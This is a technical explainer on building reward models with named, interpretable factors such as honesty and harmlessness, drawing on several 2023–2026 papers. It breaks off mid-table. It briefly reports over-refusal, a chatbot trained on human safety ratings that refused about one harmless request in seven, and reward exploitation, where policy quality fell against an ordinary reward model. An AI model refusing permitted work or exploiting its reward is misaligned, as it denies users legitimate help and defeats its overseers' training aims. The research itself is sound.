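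Suppose every version of the model gives a 50% chance that the second answer is more honest. Both terms equal 1 bit, and the gain is zero because the versions all make the same prediction. Now suppose half the versions give 10% and half give 90%. The average is still 50%, so the first term is still 1 bit, but each version's prediction is more confident, so the second term falls to 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, and the label will help to show which versions are wrong.

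On UltraFeedback, choosing labels this way improved concept accuracy faster than choosing them at random, across five random seeds, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. A rule that favoured concepts with a large effect on the predicted reward came second, and choosing the most variable concepts made little difference. Laguna and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table.

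The test was easier than one using human choices, because the preferences were a linear combination of the ten concept labels and the concept set was therefore complete by construction. Surprisingly, better concepts still didn't lead to better preference predictions. Laguna and colleagues suspect that noisy feedback made preference accuracy unstable. Alternatively, the model may already have been able to predict preferences from scores that didn't match their names, which would be a sign of leakage. The researchers did not train a policy against the reward, so its effect on a chatbot is unknown.

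They also warn about encoders, the models that supply h. For the main test they used Llama 2 7B because it was released before UltraFeedback. When they switched to Llama 3 8B, which came out later and may have been trained on the dataset, h already correlated strongly with the concepts, and collecting concept labels brought little or no improvement. An encoder like this can make it hard to tell whether a labelling method works. However, Llama 3 is also a stronger model, and Huo and colleagues found that chat models represent some of these qualities before any reward training. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that prior exposure to the dataset caused the strong correlation.

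### Asking a language model for the scores

A developer can also ask a language model to rate each quality instead of using trained heads. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model gets 13 questions about an answer, including whether it is factually correct, easy to read or too long. It sees one question at a time and replies with a number from 1 to 10.

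Go and colleagues rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, add the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, and fit a logistic regression to preference pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ_c λ_c · (r_c(A) − r_c(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward written as a weighted sum of 14 features, so training has only 14 coefficients to find.

One of the paper's examples is the question of what a person can create with the programming language Java. Answer A is a sentence saying that people use Java to write computer applications, and answer B is the single word "Robots". The paper gives GPT-3.5's scores for five of the features. Multiplying the differences between the two answers' scores by the fitted coefficients gives the following contributions.

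| Feature | A's lead over B | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2.26 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Enough detail | 0.99 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Considers the context | 2.36 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0.00 | 0.184 | 0.00 |

The contributions sum to 0.93, so these five features alone predict a 72% preference for A. A single score can't explain a preference this way. It is a problem, though, that factuality contributes the most, because "Robots" isn't false: people do program robots in Java. GPT-3.5 seems to have marked down a curt answer on factuality as well as on detail.

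The coefficients also depend on which model does the scoring. Readability has a weight of +0.184 when GPT-3.5 supplies the scores and −0.120 when Flan-T5 does, and the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.246 to 0.037. Because features such as helpfulness, detail and specificity overlap, weight can shift between them without making the regression's predictions much worse, so a coefficient is weak evidence of what the annotators cared about.

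Compositional models still chose good answers. Go and colleagues had a small policy write 16 answers to each prompt, selected the best according to each reward model, and asked Claude 2 to compare the selected answer with a randomly chosen one. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the compositional model's selections won 74% of the time with Flan-T5 as the scorer, while those of an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 won 59%. On a second dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference within the margin of error. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the compositional model's selections won 81% of the time on the first dataset and 67% on the second, from a single run.

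### Rules and rubrics

The questions can be much narrower than "is this helpful?". Mu and colleagues at OpenAI designed Rule-Based Rewards specifically for how a chatbot should handle unsafe requests. They had found that annotators with vague instructions rely on their own habits. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those with an American hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

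The method has four steps:

1. Developers write propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
2. A language model acting as the grader reads the prompt and the answer, and its probability of replying "yes" to proposition i becomes the feature φᵢ.
3. Rules rank the combinations. If the chatbot should refuse a request, a brief apology with a refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and the forbidden content ranks lowest.
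4. A language model writes four answers of differing quality to each prompt, and training fits the weights wᵢ so that the total reward puts them in the right order.

The total reward is

R = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness alone. The loss for a pair of answers is max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)). It is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point, and a lead of 0.3 leaves a loss of 0.7. With about 20 weights to fit, training takes a few minutes on a laptop. The only human labels were for 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

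Mu and colleagues ask the grader about features that a reader can find in the text, never whether an answer is harmful in general. InstructGPT's developers had also dropped that general question. The drawback of asking about specific features is that someone must decide in advance what a good refusal looks like.

They trained three chatbots and had researchers assess their replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

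| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is low if either is low. Training on human ratings produced the safest chatbot, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. The chatbot trained with rules avoided most of those refusals but allowed a little unsafe content. Its F1 is only 1.3 points higher than that of helpfulness training alone, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so its advantage over the chatbot trained on human ratings is clearer.

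R_helpful has no named parts, so it acts like the residual channel of a concept bottleneck. If it gives judgmental refusals higher scores, the weight on "judgmental" must first offset that advantage. The weight therefore shows how much the rules had to add to this particular reward model, and would not suit another.

Rule-Based Rewards apply the same propositions to every request of a given type, while rubric rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, use a different list of criteria for each prompt. A judge, usually a large language model, checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 6 to 11 criteria per question in a set of science questions from the Rubrics as Rewards project.

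A criterion for a physics problem might be that the answer converts the temperature to kelvin. Anyone can understand and check that, but it is useless for a question about contract law. Rubrics therefore provide separate factors that aren't reusable, and only the judge carries over to the next question. The weighted sum also brings back some of the original problem, because answers that satisfy quite different criteria can receive the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

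Policies learn from these rewards. In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Training increased the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the answers became a third shorter. The experiment also used these 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints, so the true improvement is probably somewhat smaller.

### Cost and reliability

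Trained heads need many labels but take little compute to run. Scoring with prompted models requires few labels, but each added factor increases the compute needed per answer.

| Method | Labels | Work per answer | To add a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | About 585,000 rated answers, and a million preference pairs for the gate | One pass for all 19 scores | Collect ratings and fit a head |
| Compositional preference models | Up to 20,000 preference pairs | 13 questions to a model | Write a question and refit the coefficients |
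| Rule-Based Rewards | 518 labelled answers | One question per proposition | Write and tune a prompt, then refit the weights |
| Rubric rewards | None, if a prompted model judges | Usually one question per criterion | Write a criterion |

The difference in running costs matters because reinforcement learning scores very many answers. Compositional models need even fewer labels than the table indicates. Go and colleagues trained pairs of these models on separate data, and the two models in each pair agreed closely with as few as 500 examples each, whereas ordinary reward models trained on the same amounts disagreed.

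The accuracy of prompted scores depends on the model that produces them. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their labelled propositions, and accuracy rose with size from 44% to 68%, 75% and 94%, with the largest grader comparable in size to GPT-4. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small policy with five different judges and found that the results varied substantially with the choice of judge. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge. Results were better when the researchers gave more weight to confident judges and ignored answers on which the judges disagreed strongly.

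*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the wording of a criterion and the format of the judge's reply also affect the score. Written critiques give more detail than yes-or-no checklists but are harder to turn into a number. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes three recurring faults: the judge applies the same rubric inconsistently, gives scores without checkable evidence, and uses the scale differently from human raters. Writing a better rubric or choosing a stronger judge isn't enough to remove these faults.

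Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same models. They gave each model a question, an answer and one criterion. Either the model wrote its verdict, or a trained linear head predicted the verdict from the model's representation h. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels. The scores below show agreement with those labels on the science questions, measured by macro-F1 (an average over the "yes" and "no" verdicts, where 1 is perfect).

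| Model size | Written verdict | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.864 |

The smaller models seem to represent whether an answer meets a criterion, but their written verdicts are often wrong. On a second dataset with a simpler format, the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts were 89% accurate and its head's were 91% accurate, so the head's advantage depends on the model and the task.

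For the reinforcement-learning test, Xie and colleagues trained a head on 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. They then trained one policy against the 1.7-billion-parameter model's head and another against the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. Judging took 2.3 hours with the head and 25 hours with the written verdicts. The whole run was only 1.26 times faster with the head, because the system processes many judgments in parallel and also does other work. The policy trained with the head finished with a rubric score of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the other policy and 0.232 before training.

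Unlike ArmoRM's, this head takes the criterion as part of its input, so a single direction represents "the answer meets the stated criterion", whatever that criterion is. A developer can add a new criterion by writing it down, as with a prompted judge, but the model has to process the answer again for each criterion. ArmoRM produces 19 scores in one pass but needs new ratings to add a twentieth.

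Labels written by a model also pass on that model's errors. When members of Xie's team checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts, they agreed with 91%, weighted by importance. They disagreed mostly about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity, and less often about facts or explicit constraints. Honesty and harmlessness are more like these softer qualities, so a head trained on GPT-4o's verdicts may be less reliable for them than the 91% figure suggests.

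### Training preferences and attributes together

Preference pairs are easier to collect than careful ratings. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use them to make up for a shortage of ratings. Their reward model, SMORM, has one preference head w_S and several attribute heads wₖ that read the same h. Unlike ArmoRM, it also trains the underlying language model, so both kinds of data shape h:

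L = −log σ(w_S·(h_chosen − h_rejected)) + Σₖ (wₖ·h − ratingₖ)².

The first term averages over preference pairs and the second over rated answers. The two datasets don't need to share any prompts or answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of head trained alone with the same kind trained jointly. They tested the attribute heads by averaging the heads' scores and checking how often the average picked the better answer on RewardBench, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

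| Base model and preference pairs | Attribute heads, alone → joint | Preference head, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 55.8 → 65.4 | 64.2 → 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 50.6 → 63.6 | 68.2 → 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | 66.0 → 79.9 | 68.5 → 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs | 76.3 → 80.7 | 76.3 → 79.8 |

The ratings came from HelpSteer2 in the runs with 40,000 pairs and from UltraFeedback in the others. Joint training improved every average, although the attribute heads got slightly worse at hard chat questions in both runs with 400,000 pairs. The gains over the best rival method for improving a preference head were much smaller, between 0.3 and 1.5 points.

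An 8-billion-parameter version of SMORM with a gating network like ArmoRM's scored 90.4 on RewardBench, the same as ArmoRM. This average omits one RewardBench category, so ArmoRM's figure differs from the 89.0 above. SMORM used 20,000 rated answers and 80,000 preference pairs, about one-sixteenth of ArmoRM's data, but it started from a slightly newer base model, which may have helped.

The preference head also became harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against it and measured their quality with a separate reward model as a proxy for human judgment. On prompts similar to the training data, quality kept rising with the joint model but rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model.

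They offer two theorems to explain these results. The first concerns the average of the K attribute scores:

(1/K) Σₖ wₖ·h ≥ c · (w_S·h) − ε.

Here c and ε are constants that don't depend on the answer. The theorem assumes that h is bounded, that the data vary in every direction of h, and that attribute ratings and preferences are positively related overall. If c is positive, a high preference score then guarantees a minimum average attribute score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on the preference head alone should still do reasonably well on the attributes.

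The guarantee applies to the average score, not to each attribute, so an answer could score 0.85 on four attributes and 0.1 on honesty and still average 0.7. If ε is large, the guaranteed minimum may be too low to be useful. The proof also treats h as fixed, so it doesn't explain why training h on both kinds of data would help.

The second theorem states that, with enough data, training both heads jointly gives each a lower expected error than training it alone, because each dataset provides information about the parameters the heads share. This assumes that a single h can serve both purposes, but the drop on hard chat questions suggests that the two conflict somewhat in practice.

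RewardBench can't show whether joint training makes the honesty head a better measure of honesty, which is what matters for named factors. It tests only whether the average of the attribute heads picks the preferred answer, and that average would also improve if preference training pulled every head towards general quality. This would be the same kind of leakage that joint training caused in concept bottlenecks.

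## Turning a stated reason into a reward direction

Ratings and prompted scores require someone to decide in advance which qualities to ask about. Annotators who compare two answers usually know, or believe they know, why they prefer one. They can give that reason as they make the comparison, and a reason such as "it is honest" names the quality that decided their choice. A text encoder, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector, can then convert the reason into a direction. In principle, this produces a named reward factor without anyone having to fit a head for it.

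*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method based on this idea, and tests it on simulated robots with machine-generated reasons. An older and simpler method shows what a reason adds to a comparison, and part of ReCouPLe is the same method in another form.

### What a reason leaves out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people who explain a choice also imply which features didn't matter. Suppose a mushroom forager prefers mushroom A to mushroom B "because of its colour". This implies that weight didn't matter, so she should still choose A if the two mushrooms swapped weights. The method swaps the weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same label. Each mushroom has six features, so a reason that mentions one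 of them leaves 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five.

The effect on the reward is easy to derive. Let d_m be A's lead over B from the features she mentioned and d_u its lead from the rest. The original pair and the pair with everything unmentioned exchanged contribute the losses

−log σ(d_m + d_u) − log σ(d_m − d_u).

For any given d_m, this sum is smallest when d_u = 0. Training therefore pushes the reward to ignore whatever the forager left out.

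Peng and colleagues also asked which mushroom was better on each feature and added a Bradley–Terry loss for those answers. In simulations, combining these answers with the overall choices produced an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than using the choices alone, especially when only one of the six features affected the reward. The combination also did better in a flight-booking task that used people's written descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

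Collecting reasons seems to take little extra time, although the evidence is thin. In a study with 36 people, twelve only chose between mushrooms, twelve also compared them feature by feature, and twelve did both and described what mattered. The second group took significantly longer than the first, but the third did not. This is odd, because the third group had the most to do, and groups of twelve are too small to rule out a moderate increase in time.

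The exchange works because each mushroom is represented as a list of separate features. Nobody can move toxicity from one answer to another without changing something else, and Peng and colleagues give toxicity as an example of this difficulty.

### ReCouPLe: a sentence as an axis

ReCouPLe makes a similar separation inside the representation space, so nobody has to edit the examples. A trajectory, which is a recorded stretch of robot behaviour, takes the place of an answer. An encoder turns it into a vector φ. A frozen text encoder, T5, turns the description of the task into a vector θ, and the reward is

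r = φ·θ.

The same text encoder turns the stated reason into a vector ψ. ReCouPLe keeps the directions fixed and trains only the representation φ, whereas ArmoRM learned its directions on top of a frozen representation.

The next step splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward as well:

r = φ∥·θ + φ⊥·θ = r∥ + r⊥.

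Here r∥ is the part of the reward that the reason accounts for, and r⊥ is everything else.

Take ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the annotator prefers trajectory A to trajectory B for the stated reason.

| | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The total favours B, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the annotator's choice, A, a probability of only 27%. The reason part favours A and gives it a probability of 65%. Something other than the stated reason is shifting the total towards B, and three losses correct this.

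The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to r∥ alone:

L_reason = −log σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B)).

It is 0.44 in the example, and it falls as the reason part comes to explain the choice.

A consistency loss then restricts r⊥, and it comes in two variants. The equality variant requires the rest of the reward to be the same for both trajectories:

L_eq = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))² = (0.8 − 2.4)² = 2.56.

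The inequality variant asks only that the reason part contribute more to the preference than the rest does. Write d∥ for A's lead in r∥, here 0.6, and d⊥ for its lead in r⊥, here −1.6. Then

L_ineq = −log σ(d∥ − d⊥) − log σ(d∥ + d⊥) = 0.11 + 1.31 = 1.42.

Making r⊥ oppose the annotator's choice would lower the first term. The second term, an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward, prevents that. The sum has the same form as the mushroom losses above, with d∥ in place of d_m and d⊥ in place of d_u. The inequality variant therefore has the same effect as swapping everything the annotator didn't mention between the two trajectories, without editing the trajectories themselves. Like the equality variant, it is smallest at d⊥ = 0, but it penalizes other values much less when the reason explains the choice well. With d∥ = 4 and d⊥ = 1, the equality penalty is 1, while the inequality loss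 is only 0.02 above its value at d⊥ = 0.

The last loss is the ratio regulariser, which limits the share of the reward that r∥ may take up:

L_ratio = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α).

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. In the example, r∥ makes up 60% of A's reward, so a limit of α = 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.1. Without a limit, training could move the entire reward into r∥ and leave nothing for qualities that the reason doesn't cover.

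The total loss is a weighted sum of the three losses. In concept-bottleneck terms, r⊥ is a residual channel, and the consistency loss limits how much of a preference that channel can explain. The final reward is still φ·θ, so scoring a new trajectory does not require a stated reason.

### Cubes that change colour

Hwang and colleagues first tested whether reasons protect against spurious features. A simulated robot arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. Each task had 1,000 training pairs of trajectories. In each pair, the arm handled the larger cube in one trajectory and the smaller cube in the other, and every pair came with the reason "the cube is larger". During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours for the test.

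The table shows how often each reward model scored the right trajectory higher after the swap. The model in the second row is a simple adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method to free text. It adds a Bradley–Terry loss on φ·ψ but leaves the rest of the reward unrestricted.

| | Pick (two tasks trained) | Place (two tasks trained) | Mean of four tasks | Mean of four tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
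| Preferences only | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.705 |
| Added reason score | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.889 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.878 | 0.985 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.985 |

In the first three columns, the models received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. With two tasks, the equality variant was clearly best. With four, it did only barely better than a model trained without reasons, and the inequality variant did worse than that model. The gains were much larger when the models received camera images instead.

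Most of ReCouPLe's benefit came from the consistency loss, which prevents the rest of the reward from explaining the choice. Without it, mean accuracy across the two tasks after the swap fell from 0.872 to 0.726. (The separate scores in the paper's table average 0.880, not 0.872.) The remaining model, with only the reason loss and the ratio regulariser, did about as well as one that ignored reasons altogether. Removing the regulariser too made no difference with two tasks and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with four.

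Under these formulas, the words "the cube is larger" don't by themselves tie the axis to size. If the model trained only on the picking task, where the larger cube is always red, the encoder could place redness along ψ and satisfy every loss. Redness would no longer satisfy every loss once a second task shared the same ψ but had the colours reversed. The reason identifies which comparisons have a common cause, but those comparisons must vary for the model to learn what the cause is.

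A second test fits this explanation. Hwang and colleagues trained models on two pushing tasks, using several different reasons. The background colour indicated the preferred trajectory, and the colours were again reversed between tasks. After a swap, the inequality variant was right 79.3% and 90.0% of the time, the equality variant 71.3% and 76.0%, and a model without reasons 36.7% and 22.7%.

Three variations on the cube experiment bear on how many reasons a developer would need and how uniform they must be:

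- Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, including "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised the equality variant's accuracy on picking from 0.820 to 0.867.
- With reasons for only 25% of the pairs, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the others, accuracy on picking was 0.783. The model trained on both tasks without reasons scored 0.600.
- Doubling the number of pairs to 2,000 per task raised accuracy on picking to 0.913 for the equality variant and to 0.693 for preferences alone.

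### Transfer to an unseen task

Because tasks can share reasons, a reward trained on some tasks might work on another. Hwang and colleagues trained on three tasks from Meta-World, a robotics benchmark: pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it around a wall to a goal, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. The held-out task was lifting the puck to a goal with no wall. The model scored this task using the same encoder φ, with the embedding of the new task's description as θ.

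The reasons were synthetic here too. Meta-World's own reward is a sum of components such as grip and progress towards the goal, and the trajectory with the higher total counted as preferred. The simulation then picked one component as the reason, with probability proportional to e^Δ, where Δ is the preferred trajectory's lead on that component. If three components had leads of 2, 1 and 0, they would be picked 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This imitates a person who usually gives the main reason but sometimes a lesser one.

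On the unseen task, the equality variant ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly and the inequality variant 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for preferences alone and 55.3% with an added reason score. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure is an average over three training runs, but the test had only 100 pairs, so each has a sampling error of about five percentage points. Accuracy was also low on one of the training tasks, where no model exceeded 66%. ReCouPLe's reward still produced better controllers for the unseen task than the alternatives did, with up to twice the performance, according to the paper.

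Hwang and colleagues expected the inequality variant to work better when pairs differ in many ways and reasons vary. The background test supports this, but the equality variant did slightly better on the unseen task.

### Reasons as labels and as emphasis

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons without turning them into directions. In 350 comparisons of simulated off-road driving, people chose the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model has one head for the reward and another that predicts the ticked reasons, and both take the same representation as input. As with any classifier on h, the second head can predict the reasons correctly even if the reward doesn't depend on them.

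Nayak and colleagues also tried a regulariser that needs no stated reasons and penalises large or rapidly changing rewards. They trained a driving policy on each learned reward, giving it a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 alongside the ordinary task reward.

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Chosen in blind comparisons (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
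| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Preferences and regulariser | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but the regulariser helped at least as much in every column. With so few comparisons, some of the benefit from reasons may come from protection against overfitting. Hwang and colleagues' added reason score, which also left the reward free to use other information, was similarly weak in the cube experiment.

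*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses the reason for a preference to set its strength. In its method, DROPJ, a person compares two clips from a car-racing game. If the person rejects a clip because the car drove onto the grass, the preferred clip gets a target probability of 1. If both clips are safe and one is faster, the target is 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1 points, while no finite gap reaches a target of 1. Differences in safety therefore end up with larger reward gaps than differences in speed.

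With 500 comparisons, the resulting car spent significantly less time on the grass than two versions trained on preferences alone (p = 0.004 and 0.02), but it scored lower in the game than the better of them. Giving reasons increased the time per comparison from 7.1 or 7.4 seconds to 7.9. The output is still a single reward, so nobody can read a safety score from it or change the emphasis without retraining it.

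### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Language-model judges offer more direct evidence about text. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to write out its evidence before it gives a verdict. The judge lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, checks both answers against each criterion, and picks a winner. Differences in fact or reasoning count as material, but differences in length or formatting count only if the prompt specifies them.

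Training rewards the judge for both the verdict and the evidence:

R = R_out · (1/K) Σ s.

R_out is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. K is the number of items in a reference list of evidence, and each s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well one of the judge's claims matches an item on that list. Each claim can match only one item, and only the first K claims count. Suppose the list has four items and the judge makes ten claims. If two of the first four match, with scores 0.9 and 0.6, the reward is 1.5/4, or about 0.38. These limits stop the judge from earning credit with one vague claim or a very long list.

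Chen and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs about which human annotators had agreed.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Reference evidence found | Correct verdict on the wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example judgments | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdict and evidence | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

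Rewarding verdicts alone barely changed accuracy but doubled the share of correct verdicts that rested on the wrong evidence. This is like picking the large cube because it is red rather than because it is large, and accuracy on familiar data would hardly reveal the problem. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, supplied the reference evidence, so the test measures agreement with that model's account of why people chose as they did.

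On RewardBench, the finished judge scored 86.1, below ArmoRM's 90.4. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a response's style affects a reward model's judgment, it scored 76.1, above ArmoRM's 67.7. Supervising reasons therefore seems to help most where a superficial cue could mislead the model. But the judge's criteria, like those in a rubric, are specific to each case, so they don't provide a reusable honesty score.

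### When the stated reason is not the real one

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that ReCouPLe assumes the stated reasons are correct. In their simulations, they derived each reason from the same reward that produced the preference. Peng and colleagues used human participants, but told them which features made a mushroom tasty. Neither experiment tested annotators who are wrong about their own motives.

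An annotator may prefer an answer because it is long and confident but, when asked for a reason, say that its facts are right. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, which they say often form an intuitive preference when they can see both answers and then construct criteria to defend it. To prevent this in their example judgments, they used one step to list the differences between the answers and a later step to write the criteria from that list, without access to the full answers.

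A false reason can do more damage in ReCouPLe than no reason. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and the annotator prefers the longer one "because the facts are right". The reason loss requires the preferred answer to score higher along the factuality axis. Since the answers are equally accurate, the difference in score has to come from something else, such as length. The consistency loss makes this worse by discouraging the rest of the reward from accounting for length. If annotators make this mistake often, the factuality score will partly measure length (leakage).

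Kazantzidis and colleagues provide some evidence about how many errors a method of this kind can tolerate. When they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's performance fell only slightly, but it broke down once more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong. A second person labelled the same clips and disagreed with the first on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, not counting pairs that either person skipped.

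Driving onto grass is visible on the screen, which probably explains the 2%, but dishonesty often isn't visible in an answer. ReCouPLe worked when a quarter of the pairs had reasons, so a developer could collect reasons only where someone can check them, as with factual claims.

### From robot movements to answers

Hwang and colleagues name real robots as the next test and don't propose applying ReCouPLe to language models, so what follows is an extrapolation from their formulas. The reward model's representation h, passed through a trained layer to match the text encoder's dimensions, would serve as φ. The vector θ would encode a description such as "a good answer to the user's request". Sentences such as "it is honest", "the facts are right" and "it avoids harm" would supply fixed axes ψ, and each comparison would have one of these sentences as its reason. After training, φ·ψ would score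 every answer on each axis.

The first difficulty appears when the reason part of the reward is written out in full:

r∥ = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ‖ψ‖².

The factor φ·ψ depends on the answer, but ψ·θ depends only on how the text encoder represents two sentences. If ψ has length 1, the difference in r∥ between two answers is the difference in their honesty scores multiplied by ψ·θ.

| ψ·θ | Lead in honesty score needed for a one-point lead in r∥ |
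|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0 | No lead is enough |
| −0.1 | −10 |

If ψ·θ is zero, r∥ is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the reason loss. All of the reward then lies in r⊥, so the equality variant would push the two answers towards the same total reward and erase the preference. If ψ·θ is negative, training lowers the honesty score of answers that annotators preferred for their honesty. The total reward could still rank answers correctly, so a test of preference accuracy might not reveal that the axis is reversed.

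The cube experiment probably avoided this problem, because the task descriptions and the reason both mentioned a "larger cube". Hwang and colleagues don't report the values of ψ·θ. A developer can calculate these values before collecting any data and reword the task description if they are too small. But then the wording partly determines how strongly each quality counts, and switching to another text encoder could change all of those strengths.

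The second difficulty is that sentences with similar embeddings tend to give an answer similar scores. Suppose the vectors for "it is honest" and "the facts are right" both have length 1 and a similarity of 0.9, for example ψ_hon = (1, 0) and ψ_fact = (0.9, 0.44). An answer with φ = (2, 0) then scores 2 on honesty and 1.8 on factuality. An equally honest answer that scores zero on factuality needs φ = (2, −4.1). The encoder can learn to produce that vector, but this requires a large move along the second axis, which neither sentence describes, and the consistency loss may penalise the move. A developer could instead subtract the overlap from the factuality vector to make the two perpendicular, but factuality would then have the direction (0, 1), which no longer matches the text encoder's vector for "the facts are right".

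Text also makes the equality variant harder to justify. Two cube trajectories differ in little besides which cube the robot handles, while two answers can differ in length, tone, detail and relevance at once. An annotator may choose the more honest answer even though the other is better written. Requiring r⊥ to be equal would then train the reward to ignore a real difference in quality. The inequality variant is more tolerant, but it helped little in the cube task when the models received numerical input.

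Finally, text examples need the same kind of variety that separated size from colour in the cube experiment, because an honesty axis, like an honesty head, can learn wording instead of honesty. A similar experiment with text would make honest answers longer than dishonest ones in one subject and shorter in another, attach the same reason in both, and reverse the lengths for the test. If the honesty score still identified the honest answers after the reversal, the axis could not have learned length instead.

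## Finding factors in preference data without labels

Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of plain comparisons, and several research groups have tried to recover the factors behind people's choices from the choices alone. Comparisons don't contain enough information to do this, so every method adds an assumption about what the factors look like. A person or a language model then has to name the factors.

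### Why preferences don't fix the factors

Write c for the list of an answer's factor scores and w for the list of their weights, so that the reward is w·c. Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning a way of mixing the scores that loses no information. Then

w·c = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ac).

Here A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The identity holds because the right-hand side equals wᵀA⁻¹Ac, and A⁻¹A cancels. The right-hand side is therefore a second reward model, with factors Ac and weights A⁻ᵀw, that gives every answer the same reward as the first. Both models predict the same preferences and have the same Bradley–Terry loss on any dataset, so more comparisons can't distinguish them.

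Suppose the factors are c = (honesty, harmlessness) and the weights are w = (1, 1). If the transformation A replaces honesty with the sum of the two scores and leaves harmlessness unchanged, the new factors are (honesty + harmlessness, harmlessness) and the new weights are (1, 0).

| | Honesty (weight 1) | Harmlessness (weight 1) | Sum (weight 1) | Harmlessness (weight 0) | Reward in both models |
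|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
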